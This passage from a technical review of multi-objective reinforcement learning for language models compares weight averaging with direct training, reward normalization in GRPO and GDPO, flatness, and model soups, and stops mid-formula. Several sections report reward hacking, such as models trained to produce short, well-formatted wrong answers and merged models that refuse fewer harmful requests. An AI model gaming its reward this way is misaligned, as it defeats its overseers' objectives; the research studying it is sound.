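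In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, averaging log-probabilities produced 12.8% more reward than averaging weights when helpfulness, harmlessness and humour were weighted equally. Averaging log-probabilities also generally beat PPO on the summed reward for summaries of Reddit posts, but it did worse than PPO when balancing harmlessness and humour. These comparisons leave out the KL penalty, which the researchers could not measure for their decoding method, so a higher reward does not necessarily mean a higher J.

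### Conflicting gradients

The usual explanation for poor direct training is that the rewards pull the weights in different directions. If gᵢ is the gradient of reward i, a training step follows g = Σᵢ λᵢgᵢ. *A Better Spur Should Start From Each Objective* (2026) warns that the gradient for user preferences can then interfere with skills such as accuracy. With two rewards and a small step of size η, the first reward changes by about

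η(λ₁‖g₁‖² + λ₂ g₁·g₂),

which is negative if g₂ points strongly enough against g₁.

A gradient step that lowers one reward still raises the weighted sum by about η‖g‖², and the chosen trade-off may require that loss. At an optimum without a KL penalty, the weighted gradients cancel completely. Conflict alone therefore cannot explain why a run misses the optimum of the sum.

Conflict between rewards makes their sum harder to optimize when the gradients are noisy. Suppose that in some direction the true gradients of two rewards are 1.0 and −0.9, and sampling adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each. If each reward has a coefficient of 0.5, the combined gradient is 0.05 and the standard deviation of its noise is about 0.35, roughly seven times as large. For a specialist trained only on the first reward, the gradient is twice as large as the noise, so the direct run needs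 far more samples than the specialist to move reliably in this direction.

Several algorithms adjust the gradients to reduce conflict. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) reports that one such method achieved better trade-offs in summarization and safety training than other methods that don't use reward models. But *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) cites three earlier comparisons in which a well-tuned weighted sum matched or beat these algorithms. Poor tuning may therefore cause some of the damage that seems to come from conflicting gradients.

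### Rewards of different scale and difficulty

The scale of each reward is especially important in GRPO, the algorithm T-Tech used in its joint runs. GRPO adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the mean total for the group of responses to that prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training reinforces the response. A reward that varies by several points within the group contributes much more to the advantage than one that varies by a few tenths, even if their coefficients are equal.

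*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes this dominance and a related problem. When two rewards move in opposite directions, their sum may barely vary within a group, and dividing by its tiny standard deviation magnifies noise. For example, four responses with total rewards of 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, as if the differences were large.

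*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division also discards useful information. Suppose a group has two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. GRPO gives the responses advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. It therefore reinforces a response that satisfies both rewards no more than one that satisfies only one, even though the first has twice the total reward.

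*BalCapRL* (2026) makes the broader criticism that GRPO cannot distinguish between responses that earn the same total from different combinations of rewards. The combined objective also treats these responses as equal, so this is not an error by that standard. People who care about the difference need a different objective.

Liu and colleagues' method, GDPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. They compared it with GRPO on tool calling, using one reward for correct calls, ranging from −3 to 3, and another for correct format, either 0 or 1. Averaged over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. When they kept GRPO but left out the division by the standard deviation, correct formatting was 0%. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation also changes that reward's effective coefficient, so part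 of GDPO's gain may come from a better trade-off between the rewards.

Rewards also differ in difficulty, which normalization does not fix. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B on mathematics with one reward for correct answers and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward neared its maximum after about 100 steps, while correctness dropped. Correctness later recovered under GDPO, but under GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. On the AIME competition problems, the GRPO model scored 23.1% and the GDPO model 29.4%, compared with 29.8% before training.

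On a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO, cutting the coefficient of the easy length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME responses by less than half a percentage point. The share clearly rose only when the coefficient was cut to 0.25.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they gave the length reward only to correct answers, so that a short wrong answer got no reward. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong responses rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The new reward includes the product of correctness and length, so it is not a weighted sum of the two. The gain therefore came from changing the objective as well as from better optimization.

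*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested PRISM, a method closer to averaging. PRISM keeps a separate branch for each reward within one language model, each with its own learned prefix. Another branch learns what failing responses look like. To choose each token, PRISM adds the weighted logits of the reward branches and subtracts those of the failure branch.

On tool calling with Qwen2.5-3B, outputs were correctly formatted 64.4% of the time with GRPO on the summed reward, 93.8% with GDPO and 95.2% with PRISM. Accuracy on the benchmark's own measure was 51.3%, 52.1% and 53.5%, respectively. Normalizing the rewards separately, as GDPO does, therefore gave almost all of the improvement in format without separate policies. Replacing the reward branches with one shared branch lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points.

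PRISM had a larger advantage on science questions with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, scoring 62.7 overall, against 45.0 for GDPO and 41.4 for the summed reward. With Qwen2.5-3B, all three scored between 68 and 70. PRISM uses more computation per step because every branch must process every token. In one comparison, it was near its best after about 3,000 steps, while the other methods had not converged after 6,000. Part of its lead may therefore come from faster training rather than a better final optimum.

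These comparisons depend heavily on the training setup. Both studies used the same base model and tool-calling benchmark, but GDPO's lead over GRPO in correct formatting was 29 points in Liang and colleagues' experiments and only 0.6 points in Liu and colleagues'.

If one reward often dominates the sum, direct training should also produce less balanced responses. Ghari and colleagues measured balance by dividing each output's mean reward by the standard deviation across its rewards. Averaged specialists scored higher than the combined-reward policy on all three tasks. The difference was clear for DNA sequences (3.82 against 3.14) but small for molecules (4.27 against 4.19) and summaries (4.59 against 4.55).

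### How training can lock onto a shortcut

An easy reward can do lasting damage if the policy settles on responses that earn it without doing the main task. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, using experiments where each reward measured something useful. They attribute the reward hacking to the way training combines the rewards rather than to a flaw in any one of them.

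In their main experiment, they trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 10,000 mathematics problems, sampling eight responses per problem. Three rewards, each between 0 and 1, scored whether the answer was correct, whether it followed the required format, and how long the response was. The length reward was 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, then fell to 0 at 3,000 tokens, the maximum length. The direct run added the three rewards with equal coefficients.

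A wrong answer that is short and well formatted can earn 2 of the 3 available points, while a correct answer that is neither earns only 1. Between steps 35 and 40, the average total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 25.8% to 9.0%. Responses became much shorter, and short, well-formatted wrong answers became the most common kind.

Once this happens, GRPO has little to learn from, because it compares responses within a group. If every problem were equally hard, a fall in accuracy from 25.8% to 9.0% would raise the share of groups without any correct response from 9% to 47%. In such groups, all eight responses get the same accuracy reward, so it has no effect on the update. Responses that earn all 3 points would still maximize the sum, but the policy now rarely produces them.

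Yuan and colleagues propose adjusting the coefficients during training. Their method, AMRP, gives more weight to rewards that are unstable, no longer improving, or low compared with the others. They also tested DRBO-delta, an existing method that gives more weight to the rewards that have recently improved most, and a fixed sum that counts accuracy twice as much as each other reward. The scores below are averages over three mathematics benchmarks. The last column is the mean of the three scores, so it weights them equally, as the direct run does.

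| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed sum, equal coefficients | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
| Fixed sum, double weight on accuracy | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| DRBO-delta | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

AMRP had by far the best accuracy, but the run trained directly on the equal-weight sum had a higher mean, so it did better on the equal-weight objective. The direct run's accuracy was poor partly because the coefficients gave format and length too much weight for people who mainly want correct answers.

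But the run also failed to maximize the equal-weight sum it was trained on, at least on these test problems. Its equal-weight mean was 75.35, while doubling the weight on accuracy gave 80.05 and DRBO-delta did slightly better still.

The shortfall was larger in a second experiment, which trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions with citations. One reward measured correctness and the other measured citation quality. Training on the fixed equal-weight sum scored 37.4 on correctness and 81.0 on citations, a mean of 59.2. AMRP scored higher on both, at 65.7 and 85.4, a mean of 75.6. In one example of the shortcut, a model cited a document containing the requested name, Rob Davies, but its answer described a government department instead of giving the name.

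The shortcut didn't appear in every experiment. With DeepSeek-Math-7B, training on the fixed sum raised accuracy from 8.5% to 15.9%, and AMRP reached 18.6%. When the researchers trained chat models on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, AMRP improved the mean score by less than 0.6 points.

The algorithm also mattered. With the same equal coefficients, Qwen3-4B's math accuracy was 37.5% after GRPO, 52.5% after GDPO and 54.3% after PPO. Much of the damage in the main experiment may therefore come from how GRPO processes the sum. The learning rate, ten times the one T-Tech used for its specialists, may also have contributed.

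Most of these results come from single training runs, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. AMRP was also tuned more than the fixed sum, and its headline accuracy comes from the best of the configurations tried on the same benchmarks. But even its worst configuration reached 54.5%, well above the equal-weight sum's 37.5%.

Yuan and colleagues did not test averaged specialists. A specialist trained only on accuracy could not earn reward from short wrong answers, so this problem should not arise during separate training. Averaging that specialist with others trained on format and length could still cause it if their coefficients are too high.

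### Trade-offs that a weighted sum cannot select

Even a perfect optimizer of a weighted sum might be unable to reach some desirable trade-offs. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) distinguishes the Pareto front from the convex hull, which contains only the policies that maximize some weighted sum. The hull leaves out policies in the concave parts of the front, where the front curves inwards.

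Suppose that in the earlier example C scores 0.8 on both rewards instead of 1.5, and there is no KL penalty. Responses A and B still score (2, 0) and (0, 2). If a policy must always choose the same response, C is Pareto-optimal, because neither A nor B is at least as good on both rewards. Yet no weighted sum selects C, because A or B always has a weighted score of at least 1, while C scores 0.8.

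The problem disappears if the policy can choose at random. Picking A half the time and B half the time gives an expected value of 1 for both rewards, which is better than C. In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that when a problem has finitely many states and actions, the expected rewards that stochastic policies can achieve form a convex polytope, a shape with flat faces and no dents. They also prove that every Pareto-optimal policy then maximizes some weighted sum with positive coefficients. If policies must be deterministic, some Pareto-optimal policies may not maximize any weighted sum.

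Language models are stochastic policies, so concave parts of the front are not a fundamental obstacle for RLHF. Flat faces cause a different problem. With equal coefficients, every mixture of A and B has the same weighted score, so the sum does not determine how often to choose each. With slightly unequal coefficients, the optimum is always A or always B. Qiu and colleagues point out that this gives the user little control over the balance. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (2026) also reports that weighted sums recover only the corners of the front in practice.

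The KL penalty makes the optimum unique and lets it change smoothly with the coefficients, though it changes faster when the penalty is weak (small τ). If the first reward's coefficient rises from 0.5 to 0.55 and the second's falls to 0.45, the optimal policy chooses A 1.2 times as often as B when τ = 1, but 7.4 times as often when τ = 0.1. A strong penalty therefore gives finer control over behaviour, but it keeps the policy closer to the reference and gives up some reward.

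Expected rewards can also obscure what individual users receive. A policy that alternates between A and B looks balanced on average, but each response fails completely on one reward. If A is helpful but unsafe and B is safe but useless, people may prefer C every time. A weighted sum of expected rewards cannot represent that preference. Representing it requires a reward that combines each response's scores nonlinearly, such as the rule that gives credit for brevity only when the answer is correct.

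The theory for stochastic policies also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a network of limited size may not be able to do. Hu and colleagues studied this limit in a simple case, a two-layer linear network that predicts several quantities from a shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network can reach its best performance on all of them at once. If it has fewer, there may be balanced Pareto-optimal solutions that no weighted sum can reach. Their remedy is to choose at random between several trained networks.

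Weight averaging might reach such a solution, since it does not choose its result by maximizing a weighted sum. The averaged model could then be better balanced, but its weighted sum would not be higher than the optimum of direct training. Where linear mode connectivity holds, the averaged model also cannot lie in a dent below the line between the two specialists, so such a dent cannot explain why averaging does better.

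## Do averaged weights generalize better because they are flatter?

Flatness is probably not the main reason. Averaged networks are often flatter than conventionally trained ones, but another training method produces similarly flat networks that do worse on unfamiliar data. Among separately trained models, flatness barely predicts test error. The evidence better fits the explanation that networks make partly different mistakes and averaging cancels some of them. This requires networks whose predictions differ but whose weights are close enough to average.

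### What averaging does on a quadratic loss

Near a minimum θ*, a smooth loss is roughly quadratic:

L(θ) = L(θ*) + ½(θ − θ*)ᵀH(θ − θ*).

The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss and measures its curvature. A direction is sharp if the curvature along it is high and flat if the curvature is low.

Take M networks θ₁, …, θ_M with mean θ̄. Expanding the loss around the mean gives, for each network,

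L(θᵢ) = L(θ̄) + ∇L(θ̄) · (θᵢ − θ̄) + ½(θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀH(θᵢ − θ̄).

The middle terms cancel when added up over all the networks, so

L(θ̄) = (1/M) Σᵢ L(θᵢ) − (1/2M) Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀH(θᵢ − θ̄).

The loss at the mean is therefore the mean loss minus half the average of (θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀH(θᵢ − θ̄). This reduction grows with the distance between the networks and with the curvature in the directions where they differ, so averaging helps most when the networks differ along sharp directions. If the loss curves downwards between the networks, as at the top of a loss barrier, the averaged network can have a higher loss than the networks' mean loss.

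For example, suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its training loss is 50x² + 0.5y², so x is a sharp direction and y is a flat one.

| Network | x | y | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3 | 1 | 5.0 |
| Second | −0.1 | 3 | 5.0 |
| Average of the two | 0.1 | 2 | 2.5 |

Averaging lowers the loss by 2.5. The sharp direction accounts for 2.0 of that reduction, even though the networks are five times further apart in the flat direction. The averaged network still has a loss of 2.5 because the two networks share an offset that averaging cannot remove. A direct run that reached the minimum at (0, 0) would have a loss of zero.

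The formula compares the averaged network with the mean of the individual losses, not with the best network or with direct optimization. How averaged specialists compare with direct optimization depends on the curvature of each objective. If all the objectives have the same Hessian, the weighted average of their minima is the minimum of their weighted sum. If the Hessians differ, the average can be far from that minimum. Suppose the objectives are 50x² and 0.5(x − 1)², each with a coefficient of 0.5. The combined loss is lowest at x ≈ 0.01, where it is about 0.25. Averaging the two specialists gives x = 0.5, where the combined loss is about 6.3.

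### Why a central point can win on new data

Training and test data give slightly different loss surfaces, so their minima lie in different places. In the two-weight example, suppose the test loss has the same shape as the training loss but its minimum is at (0.1, 1). Although the averaged network has a higher training loss than the network at the training minimum, its test loss is 0.5, compared with 1.0 for that network.

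That advantage depends on the direction of the shift. If the test minimum is at (−0.1, −1) instead, the averaged network's test loss is 6.5, while the other network's is still 1.0. When both shifts are equally likely, the training minimum is the better choice. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so averaging cannot move a network to a flatter region.

The flatness explanation therefore requires a loss whose curvature varies. Suppose a model has one weight x, and its training loss is 50x² to the left of zero and 0.5x² to the right. A noisy training run that hovers at a loss of 0.5 moves back and forth between x = −0.1 and x = 1. The mean of these points is x = 0.45, on the side where the loss rises more slowly.

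| Network | Training loss | Test loss if the valley shifts 0.2 to the right | Test loss if it shifts 0.2 to the left | Mean test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training minimum (x = 0) | 0 | 2.00 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Average (x = 0.45) | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The averaged network has the higher training loss but a much lower mean test loss, because it stands further from the steep wall.

### Stochastic weight averaging

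*When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) traces the idea of averaging weights from different steps of a single run back to work by Ruppert and Polyak around 1990. Izmailov and colleagues call their version stochastic weight averaging (SWA). They usually trained a network in the standard way for about three quarters of its schedule. They then kept the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, constant at a fairly high value or varied it in cycles. As training continued, they saved the weights at regular intervals and averaged them.

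On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, SWA raised the accuracy of ResNet-164 from 78.5% to 79.8% and of VGG-16 from 72.6% to 73.9%, with no more training than usual. On the larger ImageNet dataset, SWA raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% in ten epochs (passes through the training data). The ImageNet comparison favours SWA, because the original network did not get the ten extra epochs.

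To measure flatness, Izmailov and colleagues moved away from each solution in ten random directions. Training loss and test error rose more slowly around the averaged network than around the conventional one. On the line between the two networks, the conventional network lay near a steep rise in training loss, and the point with the lowest training loss was far from the point that did best on test data. These are the conditions under which a central point does better in the lopsided valley.

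Another of their experiments shows that averaging also removes noise. They trained a network from scratch at a constant learning rate, so its weights never settled. Individual checkpoints reached about 65% accuracy on CIFAR-100, but the average of those from epochs 140 to 300 reached 81.7%. Conventional training, which lowers the learning rate towards the end, reached 80.8% in 200 epochs. *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* similarly suggests that averaging weights from a single run may substitute for lowering the learning rate.

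SWA beats a conventional run whose learning rate has already fallen, even though the averaged network often has a slightly higher training loss. Noise removal alone does not explain this advantage, so it must come from better generalization. But this is not a reason to train separate specialists, because a direct run on the combined objective can average its own checkpoints with almost no extra compute.

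The averaged network also behaves much like an ensemble of the checkpoints it came from. Izmailov and colleagues found that the two gave the same label to 95.3% of test images, while consecutive checkpoints agreed on at most 87.3%. Their experiments therefore support both the flatness explanation and the explanation that averaging cancels errors.

### Model soups

*Model soups* extended averaging to separate fine-tuning runs. In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, 72 times on ImageNet with randomly chosen hyperparameters. They tested the resulting models on ImageNet and on five variants with different kinds of images, such as sketches.

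| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy on five variants |
|---|---|---|
| Best single network | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Average of all networks | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup (5 networks) | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Prediction ensemble of all networks | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The plain average did slightly worse than the best single network on ImageNet but 3.6 percentage points better on the variants. With a much larger model, ViT-G, a greedy soup of 14 networks reached 90.9% on ImageNet, compared with 90.7% for the network that did best on held-out data.

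Gains on text classification were smaller. The greedy soup beat the best single network in 10 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, while the plain average did worse in all 20. The researchers had used a wide range of learning rates, and an average performs worse when it includes poor networks or networks separated from the others by a loss barrier.

They also ran an experiment that resembles a comparison with a combined objective. Image classifiers often train on randomly altered pictures, and this experiment used three strengths of alteration. They trained one network on a random mixture of all three, and compared it with a soup made by averaging three networks. To match the compute, they trained the single network for three times as many epochs. At one learning rate, the single network scored 78.4% on ImageNet and 42.2% on the variants, while the soup scored 80.2% and 48.0%. At a lower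 learning rate, the single network scored 79.6% and 46.9%, and the soup scored 80.1% and 49.8%.

Too little training does not explain why the single network scored lower. At the higher learning rate, a run a third as long scored better, with 78.9% and 45.0%. The three training sets are for the same task, so the soup did not have to balance competing goals, as it would with separate rewards.

To explain when soups work, the researchers compared them with ensembles. For two networks with weights α and 1 − α in the average, they derive the approximation

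L_soup − L_ensemble ≈ ½α(1 − α) · (−C + V),

where C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line between the networks. V measures how much the networks' outputs differ, and it is small when the soup's predictions are confident. The soup does better relative to the ensemble when C is large, so curvature between the networks works in its favour, as it does in the quadratic example. The approximation tracked the measured differences well, except at the highest learning rate.

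The benefit of averaging also grew with the angle between the directions in which two networks had moved from their common starting point. This angle tended to be larger when the two runs used different learning rates or data alterations, which supports the idea that averaging helps more when the networks differ.

### Problems with measuring flatness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) showed that common measures of flatness can change even when the function a network computes does not. Many networks use rectified linear units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling all the weights into a layer of these units and halving all the weights out of it leaves the network's output unchanged. More generally, multiplying the incoming weights by any positive number α and dividing the outgoing weights by α preserves the output, but it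 divides the curvature for the incoming weights by α² and multiplies the curvature for the outgoing weights by α².

Suppose a network with one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b should output 1 for an input of 1, and its loss is ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give the correct output. If each weight can change by up to 0.1, the loss can rise to 0.02 from the first setting and to 0.52 from the second. The second minimum therefore looks 24 times as sharp, but it generalizes equally well because both settings compute the same function.

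Dinh and colleagues prove that, for networks of this kind with one hidden layer, rescaling can make any minimum with nonzero curvature arbitrarily sharp. Another common definition of flatness is the volume of the region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant. By that definition, every minimum of such a network is infinitely flat, so it cannot distinguish between them.

Flatness may still matter, but researchers need a measure of it that rescaling cannot change. Adaptive sharpness is one such measure because it limits each weight's change in proportion to the weight's size. If both weights in the example can change by up to 10%, the loss rises to at most 0.02 from either setting.

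In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. Across 56 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%, they found correlations that were close to zero or negative. Where the correlation was negative, flatter networks had higher errors. They also examined 50 text classifiers that differed only in random seed. On one test of unusual sentences, these classifiers' errors ranged from 45% to 95%, but the correlation between error and sharpness never exceeded 0.04.

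They also measured the CLIP networks from *Model soups*. Sharpness did not predict which networks were most accurate on ImageNet, and on three of its variants flatter networks consistently did worse. This is probably partly because high learning rates tend to lead to flatter solutions but also damage useful pre-trained features during fine-tuning.

On CIFAR-10, a simpler dataset, Andriushchenko and colleagues did find a strong correlation between flatness and accuracy for one type of network, but only among networks trained with the same data augmentation. They conclude that the right measure of sharpness depends on the data and warn against general claims that flatter minima generalize better.

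These results weaken the flatness explanation but do not refute it. Andriushchenko and colleagues compared separately trained networks with one another, and did not compare averaged networks with the networks that went into them. Moving to a flatter point within one valley could still improve generalization, even if flatness is a poor predictor of which of two valleys generalizes better.

### Averaging compared with sharpness-aware training

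Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) allows a more direct test, because it searches for flat solutions without averaging. It minimizes the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

min over θ of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε).

Each step of sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first estimates the most harmful small change to the weights, then updates the original weights using the gradient at that changed point. This roughly doubles the computation per step. If averaging works by finding flat solutions, SAM should help on the same tasks as averaging.

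*When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?* (Kaddour, Silva and colleagues, 2022) compares SAM with SWA on 42 tasks involving images, text and graphs. For two of these tasks, it also reports the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the curvature in the sharpest direction.

| Training method | Curvature, CIFAR-100 | Accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Curvature, Code2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 673 | 80.9% | 16.7 |
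| SWA | 265 | 82.6% | 16.8 |
| SAM | 237 | 82.8% | 11.3 |
| SAM with averaged checkpoints | 117 | 83.2% | 10.0 |

On CIFAR-100, flatter solutions were more accurate, as the flatness explanation predicts. The results on Code2, where a network summarizes computer code, fit less well. SWA's solutions were no flatter than those from conventional training, yet SWA raised the F1 score of both networks tested by 0.7 to 0.8 points. SAM's solutions were much flatter, but SAM raised the score by only 0.4 to 0.6 points. Averaging SAM's checkpoints gave the flattest solutions and the highest scores.

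The two methods also helped on different kinds of tasks. SAM was the best method on 7 of 10 language tasks, while SWA was never the best and often had no effect. On graph tasks, SWA improved 10 of 12 results and SAM only 4. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that SWA stays in the same valley as conventional training, while SAM ends up across a loss barrier.

The curvature figures have the weakness that Dinh and colleagues identified, because rescaling a network's layers changes the eigenvalues of the Hessian. Kaddour and colleagues also used the same general hyperparameters for every method, which may have suited some methods better than others. Still, such different results are hard to explain by flatness alone.

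A small test in *Model soups* supports the same conclusion. SAM raised the accuracy of a CLIP network on ImageNet from about 79.2% to 79.6% but lowered it on the variants from 45.1% to 43.8%. Averaging two conventionally trained networks improved both scores, to 79.8% and 46.5%. Averaging two SAM networks helped only about half as much.

### Variance and diversity

*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* offers a rival explanation. It starts from the similarity between weight averaging and ensembling, and divides the expected squared error of an average of M networks into four parts:

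expected error = bias² + (1/M) · variance + ((M − 1)/M) · covariance + O(Δ²).

- **Bias** is the difference between the correct answer and the prediction that the training procedure gives on average over many runs.
- **Variance** measures how far the prediction of a single run typically lies from that average prediction.
- **Covariance** measures how far two runs tend to deviate in the same direction.
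- **Locality**, the last term, grows with the distance Δ between the networks' weights and their mean.

Suppose the variance is 1 and ten networks are close enough to average. If the covariance is 0.6, averaging reduces the part of the error due to variance and covariance from 1 to 0.64. If the covariance is 0.2, that part falls to 0.28. The bias stays the same in both cases. Even with an unlimited number of networks, the bias and the covariance remain as the shared error.

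The decomposition and the quadratic formula describe the same gain. If a network's outputs change linearly with its weights and the loss is half the squared error, then (θᵢ − θ̄)ᵀH(θᵢ − θ̄) equals the mean squared difference between network i's outputs and the averaged network's. A direction is sharp because moving along it changes the outputs. The gain in the quadratic example therefore comes from disagreement between the networks, and would be smaller if the loss between them were flatter.

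The researchers relate the four terms to two ways test data can differ from training data. When the inputs look different, for example paintings instead of photographs, the training data constrains the predictions less and the variance rises, which averaging helps with. When the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the bias rises, and averaging does not help. They confirm this on a version of a handwritten-digit dataset in which colour predicts the label during training but the relation is reversed at test time. All the networks learn to rely on colour, so averaging them keeps the mistake. The proof for variance assumes very wide networks and training examples that hardly interact, so it is only a rough guide to real networks.

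To test the explanation, the researchers trained classifiers on three styles of pictures and tested them on a fourth, art. Averaging checkpoints from one run and training with SAM gave similarly flat solutions, but averaging was more accurate. Combining the two gave the flattest solution but was less accurate than averaging alone. The researchers cite a similar result from the paper that introduced SWAD, a method that averages checkpoints along a run. Across five datasets, mean accuracy was 63.3% for conventional training, 64.5% for SAM, 66.9% for SWAD, and 65.5% for SWAD with SAM.

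Diversity may explain this pattern. Checkpoints from a SAM run made more of the same errors than checkpoints from a conventional run, so averaging them could cancel fewer errors. Across many sets of networks, averaging also improved accuracy more when the networks erred on the same pictures less often.

Networks from separate runs differ more than checkpoints from one run. On the art pictures, accuracy was 62.9% for a single network, 65.0% when weights were averaged along one run, and 67.3% when they were averaged across 20 runs. Using a mix of three training objectives among the runs raised it to 68.4%, although the uncertainty is about half a point. Across all five datasets, the best weight average, which combined 60 runs, reached 68.0%, compared with 67.2% for an ensemble of 20 networks.

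Too much diversity can hurt averaging. When the researchers used extreme hyperparameters or different starting weights for the final layer, the averaged network sometimes did worse than the individual networks. The covariance was lower, but the networks' weights were too far apart to average well.

The strongest evidence for this explanation comes from accuracy on pictures unlike the training data. For new inputs that resemble the training data, flatness may still be part of the reason averaged weights generalize better. SAM and SWA raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by similar amounts, and SAM also improved the CLIP network on ImageNet.

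### Optimizer noise and mergeability

More recent work examines how training makes networks suitable for averaging. Zhang, Theus and colleagues (2025), in *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?*, relate this to the random noise in each training step. They summarize the noise with

S = η / (B(1 − μ)),

where η is the learning rate, B is the batch size (the number of examples per step) and μ is the momentum, the share of the previous update that carries over into the next. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size has the same effect on S. Altering the training images adds further noise that the formula leaves out.

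In most of their experiments, they trained one network for a while, split it into two copies, finished training each copy separately and averaged them. They measured the gain of the averaged network over the two copies. As S increased, this gain rose and then fell. Neither the learning rate nor the batch size alone showed such a clear pattern.

On CIFAR-100, averaging gave a median gain of 1.2 percentage points at a learning rate of 0.2, but only 0.2 points at a rate of 0.01. The individual networks were roughly 75% accurate in both cases, so their test accuracy did not predict how much averaging would help. The gain was also larger with small batches, at about 1 point for batches of 16 examples and almost none for batches of 256. In a small language model trained on children's stories, a higher learning rate also increased the gain.

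The quadratic formula suggests why the gain rises and then falls as noise increases. With little noise, the two copies end up almost the same, so averaging has little to cancel. More noise spreads them out, but with too much, they are so far apart that the quadratic approximation fails. Zhang and colleagues also found that as noise increased, the copies' internal features became less alike and the gain from averaging grew, which supports the diversity explanation.

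Their evidence on flatness is mixed. They used task arithmetic, which adds the weight changes from several fine-tuned models to the original model, and varied the size of those changes. Accuracy depended less on this size after training at higher learning rates, but only when the networks started from weights pre-trained on other data. For networks trained on a single dataset throughout, higher learning rates led to sharper solutions.

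A larger gain from averaging does not guarantee a better final model. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on satellite images, averaging helped about four times as much at the highest learning rate as at the lowest. But the individual networks trained at the highest rate were the worst, and the best averaged model came from a moderate rate. That rate also worked best for merging models trained on two different tasks, and models trained at the highest rate merged poorly with all the others. The experiments used fairly small networks, and the researchers offer no theoretical guarantee.

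### How long to train before averaging

Longer training also makes networks differ more, but this does not always help when averaging specialists. Kozodoi and colleagues, whose overtrained specialists averaged badly, used low-rank adapters to train five specialists for each of three Qwen 3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters. Training usually stops when loss on held-out data is lowest, but plain averaging worked best at only a quarter to three quarters of that length. TIES, which removes small and conflicting weight changes, worked best at 1.5 to 5 times the usual length, depending on the model. Its best scores were 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than with specialists trained to the usual stopping point.

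The contrast was larger for safety. The 4-billion-parameter model made by plain averaging refused at most 25.5% of harmful requests, and this fell to 6% after the longest training. With TIES, the refusal rate peaked at 68.5%, when the specialists had trained for three times the usual length.

Kozodoi and colleagues explain this by comparison with random forests, which average many decision trees that each overfit the data. As training continued, the specialists' bias fell, but their variance and covariance rose. The researchers suggest that TIES filters out much of the added variance, while plain averaging leaves it in the merged model.

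They present this account as a hypothesis, and it calls for caution because they used one model family and a constant learning rate, which may have increased overfitting. They also cite an earlier study of smaller models in which overtraining made TIES worse.

The error decomposition also fits specialists less well than it fits repeated runs on one task, because it assumes that the networks come from the same distribution of training procedures, while a safety specialist and a mathematics specialist differ systematically. If only one of five specialists has learned to refuse harmful requests, a plain average keeps only a fifth of that specialist's weight change. This dilution may explain much of the low refusal rate, and it has little to do with flatness or variance.

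## Why does training reward overstate deployment reward, and is reward hacking a sharp peak?

A policy's training reward overstates its value in deployment because the prompts change and because training selects responses that the reward model overrates. Some overrated responses are on sharp peaks, where a small change to the response or the policy's weights removes much of the reward. In experiments with small language models, penalizing sharp peaks reduced reward hacking. Other reward model errors are broad, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, and a policy can still exploit them without being on a sharp peak.

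### Three parts of the gap

Let P_train be the final policy's mean proxy reward on the prompts it trained on, P_new its proxy reward on new prompts of the same kind, and P_dep its proxy reward on the prompts that users send after release. Let T_dep be its mean true reward on those deployment prompts. The overstatement is then

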